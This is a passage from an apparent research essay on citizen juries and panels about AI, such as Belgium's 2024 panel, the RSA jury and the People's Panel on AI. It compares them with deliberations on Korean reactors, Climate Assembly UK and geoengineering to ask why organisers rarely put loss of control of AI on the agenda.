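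This method can reveal things that an official report would leave out, including the interrupted question and the reason for the new speakers. But it depends on the observers' judgement. In Brussels they could follow only the French-speaking small groups, although most members spoke Dutch. They consider this a minor problem because many sessions were plenaries with interpreters and similar arguments came up in both languages. Readers cannot check the account of the speaker change, because the article does not say who was added or dropped. Observation also cannot show what members would have written after hearing other speakers, because there was no second panel to compare.

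The official record supports some of the criticisms. It lists 35 speakers and advisers, none of them identified as representing a trade union or a digital rights group. Two worked for Microsoft, and a third Microsoft employee sat on the seven-member committee that oversaw the process. The organisers also tried out Microsoft software to transcribe and summarise the discussions. This does not prove that Microsoft influenced the texts, but an organiser who expected accusations of corporate influence could quite easily have avoided involving the company in these ways.

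The criticism of the panel's conclusions is weaker. Petit and Oleart write that the economic proposals centred on private investment, low taxes and partnerships with business, and paid little attention to ethical, social or environmental effects. Members did want to encourage investment, and proposed taxing only the profits from using AI so as not to hold back growth. But they also suggested a universal basic income, called monopolies a possible danger to democracy, and devoted a text to the environment, in which they largely supported making polluters pay. They asked for a separate citizen panel on the economic system because they had not finished discussing it. Some of these ideas appear only as "avenues to explore", which may be why Petit and Oleart give them less weight.

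Members also disagreed with the AI Act. They were surprised that it treated deepfakes as low risk, and wanted stricter rules. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union publicised this disagreement in *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, which said there was still "some distance" between citizens' concerns and the Act. A government that wanted only approval for existing policy would have had little reason to do so, though the Act had already been agreed and the admission did the presidency no harm.

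Members' attitudes to AI became more favourable. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 between the start and the end of the panel, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5, even though members warned of rising unemployment and a threat to many professions in their text on work. The organisers present the changes as proof that citizen panels transform people. Petit and Oleart's account suggests another explanation, that the organisers chose speakers who would reassure members. It is impossible to tell from the two questionnaires which explanation is right, because nobody measured attitudes before and after the last group of speakers.

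### How the organisers explained their choices

The organisers had explained the design in 2024, before Petit and Oleart's article appeared. They said that the lack of an opening presentation gave members control of the agenda, and that the large number of speakers exposed them to different points of view. They asked for a broad vision because detailed recommendations about such a fast-moving technology could soon be out of date. Petit and Oleart, however, argue that without a common briefing, members took their first idea of AI from the demonstrations, and that a vague vision gave the government nothing specific to accept or reject.

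The two sides also describe the speakers differently. An article carried by IEU Monitoring (2024) says that members heard from civil society as well as universities, government and business. Petit and Oleart's narrower complaint is that critical experts on particular subjects were absent. Both statements could be true if the civil society speakers were not critics.

Hendrik Van De Velde, who co-ordinated the presidency, called the panel "the ideal way to increase citizen involvement". According to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, he also said it had produced concrete directions that would help shape the EU's strategic agenda on AI. This is hard to reconcile with the organisers' statement that the panel's views were "a message to society, not just political players". Members expected more than a message, writing that they had done their part and now wanted decision-makers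 to do theirs.

The first official reactions were limited. Members presented their report on 25 May 2024 at an event with politicians, companies and civil society groups. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence* quotes Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the European Commission, as saying that AI had great potential but that "we should ensure we leave no one behind". The quoted phrase is the panel's own wording, and the remark includes no commitment.

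### Why the wider agenda still left out loss of control

A narrow remit cannot explain the omission of frontier risk in Belgium, because the foreign ministry dealt with treaties and had asked about risks in general. The date is not a good explanation either, because governments had discussed the dangers of frontier AI at an international summit in Britain in November 2023, three months before the panel first met. Agence Europe's *beEU 2024 citizen panel to make recommendations on future of artificial intelligence* (2024) even listed safety first among the angles members would consider.

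Members may also have come across the idea in books and films on a list the organisers gave them. Petit and Oleart criticise the list for mixing works by technology executives with science fiction. It included *The Coming Wave*, in which Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, warns that societies may fail to contain powerful AI and biotechnology, and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer kills members of its crew. Members may not have read or watched either, and the published programme does not show that any speaker discussed the idea seriously.

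The format probably had more effect. Members began with 15 existing applications, and the themes they chose afterwards were mostly areas of life where people use such applications. Leaving out how AI works also made frontier risk harder to discuss. To judge whether a future system might escape control, people need at least a rough idea of how these systems are trained and why developers cannot fully predict the results. The ease of discussing concrete cases therefore remains a plausible explanation, although the organisers made these cases even easier to discuss.

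Contractors may also influence how panels are run and which subjects they cover. Missions Publiques helped to run both panels that Petit and Oleart studied, and both started with a kind of trade show and had participants sort possible futures into good and bad. The company had lobbied the Commission to hold a panel on technology before the Commission chose virtual worlds as a subject. But the Commission took its subjects from policies it was already working on, and needed a department willing to co-operate. So a contractor can help to put a subject on the agenda only if some part of the institution already wants advice about it.

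The critics did not object to the absence of frontier risk. The experts Petit and Oleart wanted to add would have spoken about data rights, working conditions, corporate power and the low-paid people who prepare data for AI systems. A panel with those speakers would have been more critical of technology companies, and perhaps fairer, but it would still have dealt mainly with present harms.

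## Charities and AI companies as commissioners

A charity that commissions its own deliberation can choose both the question and the speakers, and no statute confines it to data, health or policing. It must spend its money on the purposes in its governing document, but these are often broad. The Ada Lovelace Institute, for example, exists to make data and AI "work for people and society", which could cover anything from face recognition in a supermarket to a future system that escapes human control. A company has even more freedom. If charities and companies also ask mainly about privacy and bias, the cause must be something other than a statutory remit.

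### DeepMind's money and the RSA's question

The Royal Society for the encouragement of Arts, Manufactures and Commerce (RSA), a British charity, held a citizens' jury on AI in 2018 as part of its Forum for Ethical AI. DeepMind, the AI company in the Royal Free case, paid for the jury. The RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, published in October 2019, calls DeepMind a commissioner of the jury but says the company had no part in designing or running it. The RSA's research team set the question and agreed its focus with an advisory group, so the RSA was really the commissioner. It kept editorial control and promised to treat DeepMind's comments like those of any other interested organisation.

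The jury's question was "Under what conditions, if any, is it appropriate to use automated decision systems?" These are computer systems that make or inform decisions about a person or business, with or without AI. Between 25 and 29 people took part over four days in May, June and October. A market research company recruited them from across England and Wales and included people with positive, neutral and negative attitudes to technology. The jurors heard from 24 experts, and the RSA paid £355 to each person who attended every session.

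The RSA's jurors considered recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice. One of the police examples was a tool that helped officers in Durham choose offenders for a rehabilitation programme. Nine months after the RSA's jury first met, the ICO's jurors began work on very similar cases. The RSA, a charity using a company's money, had set almost the same agenda as the ICO, a regulator with guidance to write. This counts against the view that commissioners ask narrow questions because of their remits. A pending decision cannot explain the narrow question either, because the RSA, like the Australian researchers, had no decision to make.

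DeepMind's preferences don't obviously explain the jury's agenda either. The company's founders set out to build general-purpose AI, and it employed researchers to study the long-term safety of such systems. But it also had a more immediate reason to care about public trust, since the ICO had ruled against the Royal Free ten months before the jury began. The case at least shows that a funder with a strong interest in advanced AI may still pay for a jury about job applications.

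Jurors trusted the NHS and broadly supported automated decisions there, but worried that insurers might obtain the data. They trusted the police much less. The RSA also held two workshops on face recognition with young men from ethnic minorities. One participant remarked that 70% accuracy sounds acceptable only to people who are never at risk of being stopped and searched. The jury's conditions included unbiased training data, independent audits, a right to an explanation and an appeal, and human involvement in serious decisions.

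### The questions jurors brought with them

The RSA recorded jurors' questions about the technology, some of which went well beyond its three cases. One juror asked how far developers would take machine learning, and whether it would be "Terminator-style". Others asked whether people could stop an AI from learning at a certain point to keep control of it, and how to prevent it from becoming malicious.

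An adviser from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, had told the jurors that current systems could each do only one kind of task. She said that systems with the full range of human abilities were at least decades away and might never be possible. This was a common view in 2018. One juror asked whether it was likely to change.

The RSA classed these as technical questions. The remedies it drew from the discussion included thorough testing before use and clarity about training data, which would help with a faulty recruitment system but do little about a malicious one. It concluded that the process "seemed to assuage some of the more alarmist concerns". The ICO's jurors also mentioned robots taking over, so this was at least the second British jury to raise loss of control and then spend its time on other topics.

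The jurors may have worried less because they had learned something, but the choice of expert also mattered. In *Researching Public Trust in Datafication*, Kennedy, Steedman and Jones (2022) reflect on a one-day jury of 12 people that they held in 2019, where two of them served as the expert witnesses. They argue that experts and facilitators always influence what jurors conclude, however balanced they try to be. On this view, jurors who hear that human-level AI is decades away will naturally turn to other subjects, and a different expert might have kept them discussing it.

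The RSA said it chose a narrow question to get away from general talk about the ethics of AI and obtain conditions that organisations could apply. It also found that data and automated decisions meant little to jurors in the abstract, and that jurors became much more involved once they saw the effects on people's lives. This is good evidence that concrete cases are easier to discuss. But the jurors had asked about loss of control without a case study, so the organisers' wish for usable advice probably did more than the difficulty of abstract topics to keep that subject off the agenda. The RSA acknowledges that organisers often frame a jury's subject from the top down, and that participants may have more pressing questions of their own.

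### A council on faces, voices and fingerprints

The Ada Lovelace Institute commissioned the Citizens' Biometrics Council, which met in 2020 to consider a narrower technology. Biometric systems identify people by physical traits or behaviour, such as their faces, voices or way of walking. The Nuffield Foundation funded the institute, and Hopkins Van Mil recruited the Council's members and ran the workshops.

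The Ada Lovelace Institute had already called for a moratorium on face recognition in July 2019, and its survey that September found that most people in the UK wanted more limits on the technology. Its report *The Citizens' Biometrics Council* (2021) presents the deliberation as a way to learn what people would consider acceptable once they knew more.

Fifty people from the Bristol and Manchester areas took part. The institute reports 60 hours of workshops in total, which probably counts the Bristol and Manchester groups together, since the original plan was three weekends of about 12 hours for each group. If so, a typical member had around 30 hours. The pandemic stopped the meetings in March 2020, and they resumed online in the autumn. Speakers included police strategists, companies that sell biometric systems, regulators and the campaign group Big Brother Watch.

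Members helped develop the central question at their first weekend: "What is or isn't OK when it comes to the use of biometric technologies?" This gave them more say than most jurors get, though the institute had already chosen the subject. The institute also held separate meetings with people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, who advised on what the Council should discuss. These groups and the Black Lives Matter protests that summer helped make bias one of the main themes. Some LGBTQI+ participants felt that the discussion of race left too little time for other kinds of prejudice.

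The institute put bias on the agenda because it believed that biometric systems harmed some groups more than others and that these groups had too little say in debates about technology. A statutory body might have done the same because equality law required it to, so a sponsor's values can lead to the same agenda as a legal duty.

The institute collected recommendations from small groups without asking the whole Council to agree on them, and some of them conflict. One recommendation was for 99% accuracy in police use and at least 95% elsewhere, while another was for 100%. Even 99% accuracy would allow 1,000 errors in a crowd of 100,000. Other recommendations included a new law on biometrics, an independent body with real powers, and no large-scale use until the law was in place.

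One member had a larger fear, comparing the public to a frog in slowly heating water and asking what would happen if in 20 years people realised too late what had changed. A gradual and perhaps permanent loss of freedom would be very serious. In this scenario, governments and companies would cause it by using AI systems they still controlled on people, so it is a different danger from AI that nobody can control.

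### A people's panel beside the safety summit

The RSA and the Ada Lovelace Institute held their deliberations before 2023, when most charities had little reason to think about frontier AI. The People's Panel on AI had good reason to consider it, because the panel met in the same week as the AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK government's summit focused on frontier AI. Its objectives included deciding what individual organisations should do to make these systems safer and finding areas for joint research, such as how to evaluate what models can do.

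Connected by Data, a non-profit that campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the main funder. The Sortition Foundation chose 11 people at random to reflect the country's diversity, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. That is one fewer than the usual minimum for a citizens' jury. The organisers put the project together in six weeks. By the fourth day of bulletins, members had spent only about six hours in discussion, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023).

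Members attended the AI Fringe, a separate series of events in London meant to widen the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier safety and to include groups that such debates often leave out. They also watched recordings of the summit's closing session, where working groups reported their conclusions. They then questioned four experts, including one from the government department responsible for technology, about who should do what to govern AI.

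The organisers had started with AI that people already used, such as smart speakers, social media and job application websites. They argued that AI had been arriving for years and that people could judge it from experience. They also disagreed with the government about the summit. Just before it began, Connected by Data helped organise an open letter complaining that the event focused on remote risks and left out the people AI already affected.

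Members nevertheless took up the summit's international theme. Their first recommendation was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens (Davies, 2023, *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*). No British regulator could create such a body, and it would be at least as useful for frontier risk as for privacy or bias. Members seem to have accepted that AI needed to be governed internationally, and to have objected mainly to leaving this to officials and companies.

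Their hopes were more about everyday life. On the fourth day they wrote "postcards" from a 2028 in which AI was going well, with personalised education, better cancer research, higher crop yields, affordable housing, less screen time, and support for people who had lost their jobs. In one postcard, the future was "not frightening" because people had received a good education about AI. The ICO's jurors had also put great faith in education. Because the exercise was about AI going well, the postcards can't show how seriously members took the summit's warnings.

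The panel is evidence against explaining the choice of topic by date. Frontier risk had never had so much public attention, and the organisers deliberately met beside the summit, yet they introduced the subject through everyday AI. Their own view of which harms deserved attention is a better explanation. Time was also a constraint, since a panel of 11 people with six hours of discussion could hardly have reached a considered opinion on whether developers might lose control of their systems.

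### Asking Americans to rank the risks

The Collective Intelligence Project is an American non-profit that develops ways for people to influence new technology. Earlier in 2023, it worked with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to ask about 1,000 Americans which risks and priorities mattered most in making AI safe. The question was not limited to data, health or any particular use of AI, so participants could consider extreme risks alongside everyday ones.

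The organisers used All Our Ideas, an online tool that shows participants two statements at a time and has them choose the more important one. This is much easier than sorting a long list. The tool uses many such choices to estimate, as a score out of 100, how likely each statement is to be chosen over another picked at random.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the list has only three statements, about bias, job losses and an AI catastrophe. Catastrophe wins 30% of its contests with bias and 40% of its contests with job losses, so its score is the average, 35. If bias wins slightly more than half of its contests with job losses, catastrophe comes last. But participants still chose catastrophe in more than a third of its contests, and all of them might consider it serious.

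The score in such a ranking reflects only how often people preferred a statement to the others, so a low place for an extreme risk would not mean that they had dismissed it. Somebody might choose bias over catastrophe because they think a catastrophe is unlikely, or because they think the company can fix bias this year. The wording also matters, since a measure that sounds sensible, such as independent testing, may rank above the frightening outcome it is meant to prevent.

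The exercise was not strictly a mini-public, because its participants, though broadly representative of the American population, made their choices individually, without first questioning witnesses or working out advice together. A ranking like this records what people think now, whereas a jury is meant to find out what they would think after hearing the arguments. The difference matters most for unfamiliar subjects, and in 2023 few Americans had thought at length about how an AI system might escape control.

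OpenAI's involvement shows that a company may allow a wider question than a regulator can. That same year it gave grants to ten teams testing ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. Such questions suit a developer because it can change its products in response to the answers. They are less suited to deciding whether it should build a more powerful system at all.

Later forums have come closer to discussing control. In 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with large technology companies on a forum about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with limited supervision. A discussion of agents can easily turn to how much people should let machines do without asking, which is part of the problem of losing control. But the companies also had products to sell and wanted to know what customers would accept. The charge of citizenwashing is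 easier to make here than in Belgium, because a company that convenes the public can profit directly from the public's approval.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the Stanford lab and Missions Publiques, which had helped to run the Belgian panel, launched a coalition with a broader plan. It aimed to bring together more than 10,000 people around the world to discuss the future of AI governance. That subject could include frontier risk. The Belgian foreign ministry's questions could too, but the panel's final texts left it out.

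### Do charities follow the regulators?

Statutory remits might still influence charities indirectly. A charity that wants its jury to change something needs an official who can act on the advice. In Britain before 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) regulated personal data and commissioners oversaw biometrics and surveillance cameras, but nobody had the job of supervising frontier AI. A charity might therefore choose a topic within the ICO's remit, such as privacy, because the ICO could act on the jury's advice, even though no law required it to.

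The organisers' stated audiences, and the officials who took part, give some support to this objection.

| Exercise | Whom the organisers wanted to reach | How officials and regulation came into it |
|---|---|---|
| RSA forum | Government, businesses and civil society organisations | The RSA took its term for automated decisions from data law and ICO guidance |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | Policymakers, researchers and regulators, as well as organisations that build, buy or use biometric systems | Staff of the ICO and the Metropolitan Police advised on the design and spoke to members |
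| People's Panel on AI | People debating AI governance around the summit, in government, industry, universities and civil society | A government official joined the experts whom members questioned |

The GDPR took effect between the first and second meetings of the RSA's jury, and experts explained to jurors what it required. The jury wanted explanations and appeals, which closely resemble the safeguards in that law. Data protection law could influence the jury's question without the ICO having to approve that question. The RSA also wanted to change what companies did, so its report addresses a much wider audience than one regulator and includes a toolkit for any organisation that plans a similar exercise.

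The evidence is stronger for the Biometrics Council. Many members wanted a single independent body to oversee biometric technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute thought a new body might add to the confusion and suggested that it would be "more pragmatic" to give the powers to an existing one. It had in mind the new combined commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras. So the institute adjusted the advice to fit existing regulators, but only after members had spoken.

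In November 2022, the ICO, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Hopkins Van Mil asked members of the Citizens' Biometrics Council about the ICO's proposed approach to regulating biometric data, according to the Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023). Thirty people took part, according to Biometric Update's *UK Citizens' Biometrics Council says ICO guidance is a step in the right direction*. They thought the regulator had made significant progress but doubted that it could enforce its rules, and they suggested new laws. British regulators would have had little reason to call the members back if the Council had spent 2020 on frontier AI.

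This shows that a charity gains influence when its subject falls within a regulator's remit, which is a good reason to choose such a subject, but the institute may have had other reasons for choosing biometrics. The police had been testing face recognition in public since 2016, and Edward Bridges' case against South Wales Police was going through the courts while the institute planned the Council. The charity and the regulator may have responded to the same events. The members also addressed their demand for a new law to Parliament, which could equally have legislated on frontier AI.

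The People's Panel is harder to explain this way. In November 2023 the British government was more willing than ever to listen to advice about frontier AI, so a charity that chose its topics only to suit officials would have asked its panel about frontier risk. Connected by Data sought out those officials, but it began with smart speakers and job applications because it thought the government was paying too little attention to those subjects.

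## Deliberations on nuclear power, climate and geoengineering

Charities and companies were free to ask the public about frontier AI risk, but mostly chose other subjects. Outside AI, public bodies have asked ordinary people about dangers that are just as large or uncertain, including nuclear accidents, climate change and attempts to cool the planet artificially. These bodies were a national government, a group of parliamentary committees and a funder of scientific research.

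### South Korea: two unfinished reactors

Moon Jae-in became president of South Korea in 2017 after promising to end the country's use of nuclear power. He soon halted work on two reactors on the south-east coast, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which were 29.5% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. People who had expected jobs and other benefits from the project objected, as did critics of the wasted money. Moon then asked a panel of citizens whether work should resume, and Aju Daily reports that he promised to respect its recommendation.

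The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission, the country's nuclear regulator, had a legal duty to regulate the reactors' safety and had approved their construction in June 2016. Baek's *Final Defeat at the Supreme Court in Lawsuit to Cancel Approval* reports that Greenpeace and local residents challenged the permit and eventually lost. But the regulator did not order the deliberation. It had already decided that the reactors could be built safely, and whether the country wanted them was a political question for the government.

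The government appointed a committee of nine people from fields such as statistics and conflict management to run a deliberative poll, the method that Tomorrow's Europe had used in 2007. Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation, describes the process in detail. The committee surveyed about 20,000 people and found 5,981 who were interested in taking part. It drew 500 of them at random, balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, with the undecided as a separate group, and 471 of those selected voted.

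The participants had 33 days to learn about the subject, from 13 September to 15 October 2017. The committee sent them a 70-page book in which each side wrote a chapter, and reversed the order of the chapters in half the copies. They could also watch 11 online lectures and put questions to experts from both sides. They then spent three days together discussing safety, the environment and the economy in groups of nine or ten.

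To deal with technical uncertainty, the committee had a panel of nuclear experts check every figure in the book but left the other arguments unreviewed. This stopped either side from inventing statistics and let members judge for themselves how much a small chance of a terrible accident should matter.

On 20 October the committee announced that 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to stop (Jung, 2017, *Shin-Kori reactor construction gets go-ahead*). The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points (VnExpress, *S.Korea survey backs restarting construction of 2 nuclear reactors*), so the majority was clear. Support for finishing the reactors had grown during the process. Matsui (2020) compares this with a deliberative poll that Japan's government held in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster, when support for abolishing nuclear power rose significantly. The method therefore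 does not seem to push people towards one answer on nuclear power.

Most members voted to finish the reactors, but 53.2% thought the country should use less nuclear power in the long run, while 35.5% wanted to keep its use at the same level. Members rated safety as the most important consideration, at 6.7 out of 7. The debate had not focused on the long-term question, but the side opposed to the reactors raised it in its last presentation, so some members may have been responding to what they had just heard.

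The vote had no legal force, but Moon accepted it. He asked his supporters to do the same, according to World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*. Construction resumed, and he said that the government would allow no more new reactors. The next president abandoned that policy in 2022, and with it the panel's long-term advice. Asia Economy reports that a group of citizens has observed the construction and made suggestions since 2018, a practical result of the deliberation that outlasted Moon's policy.

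The most common criticism was that the discussions were too short. Each lasted an hour, or about six minutes per person, and the groups spent part of that hour agreeing on questions for the experts. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) adds that the process paid too little attention to people who lived near the plant. An earthquake less than 50 km away had made them more worried, but a nationally representative sample will include very few of them, which is a general problem with national panels on local dangers.

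Other critics thought that halting construction before the deliberation had put pressure on members to reject the reactors, though the $1.4 billion already spent must have encouraged them to do the opposite. The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, by a supporter of Moon's energy policy who had long argued for public participation, calls the result "ridiculous" and blames the question. The government had asked about two particular reactors, so people who wanted less nuclear power could still vote to finish them.

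### Climate Assembly UK: a target already in law

In June 2019 the UK passed a law committing it to net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050, meaning it would remove as much from the atmosphere as it still emitted. Six House of Commons select committees, groups of MPs who examine the work of government, then commissioned a citizens' assembly. According to UKERC's *Climate Assembly UK*, the committees covered business and energy, the environment, housing and local government, science, transport and the Treasury. Together they could ask about a range of subjects that most single ministries could not.

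The Climate Change Act 2008 makes ministers, rather than the select committees that commissioned the assembly, responsible for meeting the emissions target. The independent Climate Change Committee advises ministers and reports on their progress. Select committees can question ministers and publish recommendations, but they cannot set taxes or ban boilers. They can inquire into almost anything done by the departments they examine, so their remit was broad enough for them to commission the assembly.

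Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that the Commons shared the cost with two charitable funders, the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation and the European Climate Foundation. The funders had no say in what the assembly covered or how it ran. Carbon Brief discloses that it also receives money from the European Climate Foundation. Both charities had reasons to want action on climate change, but they probably had little influence on the assembly's question because it followed the new law closely.

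The committees asked the assembly how the country should go about reaching net zero by 2050. *The Path to Net Zero* (Boon, 2020) reports that the 108 members matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, location and concern about climate change. They met over six weekends in spring 2020.

This wording meant that members did not have to settle the hardest scientific issues, such as how dangerous climate change was or how fast emissions should fall, because Parliament had already done so. The committees wanted their views on how to share the costs of different policies fairly, and a person can have a sound opinion on that without understanding climate models. Experts still had to explain what each policy might achieve. Chris Stark, one of the four who led this work, ran the Climate Change Committee, an official body, so the assembly could draw on its years of published analysis.

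The fixed target was also the assembly's most obvious weakness. Members could discuss how quickly to replace gas boilers but not whether 2050 was too late or too early. Extinction Rebellion, a protest group that had campaigned for a citizens' assembly, wanted net zero by 2025. On the final weekend, members could propose additions on other matters, and they approved 39 and rejected two, according to Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero*. The additions covered subjects such as international action, education and the openness of government.

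The assembly published its 556-page report in September 2020, and one of the six committees then held an inquiry into the findings (BEIS Committee's *Findings of the Report of Climate Assembly UK*). This was a much weaker response than President Moon's to the Korean panel. He could restart construction within days, while the British MPs could only urge ministers to act. But the six British committees had no policy of their own to defend, and because their members came from several parties, they were harder to accuse of wanting a particular answer.

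### Geoengineering: asking before anyone uses the technology

Geoengineering means deliberately changing the Earth's climate on a large scale to limit global warming. Some methods would remove carbon dioxide from the air, and others would reflect sunlight back into space. In 2009 the Royal Society described the proposed techniques as "unproven and potentially dangerous". It also recommended £10 million a year for research and wanted the public involved in deciding whether and how to go further.

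The Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), which funds environmental science in Britain with public money, commissioned a public dialogue on geoengineering in 2010. No single body was responsible for dealing with the dangers of geoengineering. NERC could not have authorised anyone to cool the planet, or stopped a foreign government from trying, but it would soon have to decide which research to fund. It had no clear strategy for this, according to the independent evaluation, *Evaluation of ‘Experiment Earth?’ Public Dialogue on Geoengineering* (Orr, Twigger-Ross and colleagues, 2011). The budget was £155,000, of which Sciencewise paid £85,000.

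Ipsos MORI's *Experiment Earth?* (2010) describes how 85 people met in Cardiff, Birmingham and Cornwall to discuss geoengineering. Each group met for two days, a week apart, and 31 people came to a third day with scientists and NERC staff. They considered nine technologies, from planting trees to putting mirrors in space. The discussions excluded whether humans had caused climate change and detailed plans for cutting emissions. This frustrated some participants who came because they cared about the environment, and one told the evaluators that nobody had put the case for consuming less.

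Participants struggled to reach firm views when so much was uncertain. Ipsos MORI's account suggests they dealt with this by setting conditions for research. Before the second day, the organisers asked them to think of a question they would want answered before research began. They wanted to know whether scientists could control and reverse the effects, what the work would cost, who would regulate it, and whether it would weaken efforts to cut emissions. They gave research cautious support on these terms. They preferred removing carbon dioxide to reflecting sunlight, because removal dealt with what they saw as the cause of the problem.

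This is a useful way to consult people about a technology that does not exist yet. In 2010, nobody could predict how sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere would affect rainfall in a particular country, but people could still reasonably insist that experiments start small and that scientists be able to stop them.

*Experiment Earth?* (Corner, Parkhill and Pidgeon, 2011), a working paper reflecting on the dialogue, argues that the dialogue was too technical. One of the first graphs was labelled "Anomaly in degrees C compared to 1961-1990 average". NERC had wanted to learn about the moral and social implications of funding research, yet the programme did not formally introduce ethics or governance until the second day. The criticism is more credible because Corner and Pidgeon had both contributed to the dialogue and considered it a success overall.

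In 2024 the Belgian organisers did nearly the opposite and left out any explanation of how AI works. People need to know roughly what could go wrong and why experts disagree about it, but they don't need technical details such as the units on a graph.

*Crafting a public for geoengineering* (Bellamy and Lezaun, 2015) examines how the early exercises presented geoengineering as a single thing to debate, and how later ones tried to undo this. The word covered both tree planting and artificial clouds of particles, which have little in common except their purpose. "Frontier risk" has a similar problem. It includes both terrorists using AI to make a weapon and AI systems escaping human control, and a person may worry about one but think the other absurd.

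### What became of the geoengineering advice

The dialogue had an early effect because NERC and another research council were holding a five-day workshop at the same time to develop research projects worth up to £3.5 million. Researchers at the workshop heard the first findings, and both projects selected there included work with the public. The dialogue's longer-term influence was less certain. Orr and colleagues quote an expert involved as saying that the public's views could affect how scientists approached research but not which research NERC funded.

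SPICE, one of the two projects selected at the workshop, planned an outdoor trial. Parkhill and Pidgeon (2011), in *Public engagement on geoengineering research*, report on public workshops held as part of a "stage gate", a point at which funders decide whether a project may continue. Participants gave the trial conditional support, but it did not go ahead. The stage gate gave the public's views a definite place in a decision, which most of the AI exercises could not do.

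NERC returned to the subject in 2025, but covered only methods that reflect sunlight. Hopkins Van Mil's *Solar radiation modification* (2026) reports that 52 people spent more than 17 hours on the topic and heard from 19 specialists. The organisers recruited people with a wide range of opinions on climate change, including two sceptics. Most participants had never heard of the idea, and some thought it sounded like science fiction. By the end, most regarded it as serious research with important consequences.

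Some British jurors had first spoken about AI in the same way, asking about robots taking over or a "Terminator-style" future. NERC's participants then heard from scientists who worked on the subject, while the AI jurors went on to discuss recruitment and hospitals. This is good evidence that people can move past a first impression drawn from films without dropping the subject.

NERC was funding only computer modelling, at a cost of £10.5 million, but the organisers found they could not limit the discussion to models. Modelling can lead to laboratory work, then small outdoor experiments and eventually deployment, so participants considered all of these. Many strongly supported research, especially modelling, but few supported large experiments or deployment. Participants wanted international oversight but doubted that governments would agree on it. They also disagreed about whether private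 companies should be allowed to do the research.

The participants could still influence the principles for this research, but NERC had already committed the money. In its foreword, NERC promises to use their principles in its approach to research and to work on a framework with the government and other funders. It is too early to know how much difference this will make.

### The conditions these cases share

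| Case | Body with a duty over the danger | Decision still open | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin-Kori | Nuclear regulator | Whether to finish two reactors | Arguments from both sides, with figures that experts had checked |
| Climate Assembly UK | Ministers, with an independent adviser | How to reach a legal target | Published climate science and emissions data |
| Geoengineering, 2010 | No single body | Which research to fund, and on what terms | A Royal Society review and publicly funded scientists |

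Each commissioner had an interest in a particular decision and the authority to ask about it, but none was the specialist regulator of the danger in question. In Korea the regulator had already done its part, in Britain the committees examined the responsible ministers, and geoengineering had no regulator. Parliaments and research councils could therefore commission deliberations on frontier AI too, even without the power to license a model.

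Each commissioner also narrowed a very large danger to a manageable question. Korean citizens considered two reactors rather than the future of nuclear technology, and NERC's participants considered research into geoengineering before anyone proposed to use it. The narrower questions made the advice easier to act on but caused most of the complaints. The Korean critic wanted a question about energy policy, and some of NERC's participants wanted one about consumption. Anyone commissioning a deliberation on frontier AI would face the same choice. For example, a question about the conditions for publicly funded research would disappoint anyone who wanted to ask whether companies should build such systems at all.

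All three exercises also gave people much more time than the People's Panel on AI had, though the Korean members complained that they had too little.

### What frontier AI lacks

The Korean government could pause reactor construction for three months while citizens deliberated, at a cost of about $88 million for maintaining the equipment and site (World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*), and then restart it. Most governments have no frontier AI developer within their borders to pause, and if one that does ordered a pause, developers elsewhere would carry on. A reactor also stays the same while people discuss it, whereas an AI panel that took a year to organise might advise on systems that had already been replaced.

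Climate policy measures emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, and Britain has a date by which its net emissions must reach zero. Frontier AI risk has no common unit, so nobody can tell an assembly that a country must reduce the chance of losing control of AI by a certain amount before 2050. A commissioner therefore could not leave the science to Parliament and ask members only about fairness. Members would have to consider how likely the danger is, the question on which experts disagree most.

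Evidence about the most capable AI systems is also harder to obtain, because much of it belongs to the companies that build them, which choose what to publish. By contrast, reactor accidents have a public history, and any scientist can examine measurements of the atmosphere. Large volcanic eruptions also provide a natural parallel for sulphate geoengineering, since they put the same particles into the air and cool the planet. If the Korean committee's experts had been checking claims about such an AI system, they might have needed the developer's permission to see the test results, and the developer would have been one of the two sides.

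Geoengineering is the closest parallel to AI, because in 2010 it had no regulator, no target and no finished technology. But NERC's funding gave the council some control over early geoengineering research in Britain, because most of that work depended on public money. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a research council could attach the public's conditions to its own grants and still have no control over the largest projects.

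## Does the commissioner explain the agenda?

Governments, parliaments and research councils have asked ordinary people about very large dangers, so frontier AI is not too big a subject for a mini-public. The individual cases suggest that a commissioner's duties sometimes affect what participants discuss. Counting the exercises on AI would show whether bodies with data, health, policing or equality duties commissioned most of them.

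### A count of the exercises

There seems to be no complete list of these deliberations. Connected by Data's *Citizens' Track on AI Update* (2026) asked people who had commissioned, run or studied such exercises to nominate them for a case book, which will probably favour exercises that their organisers are proud of. The tally below is new and covers the cases already described and three more, but it is certainly incomplete.

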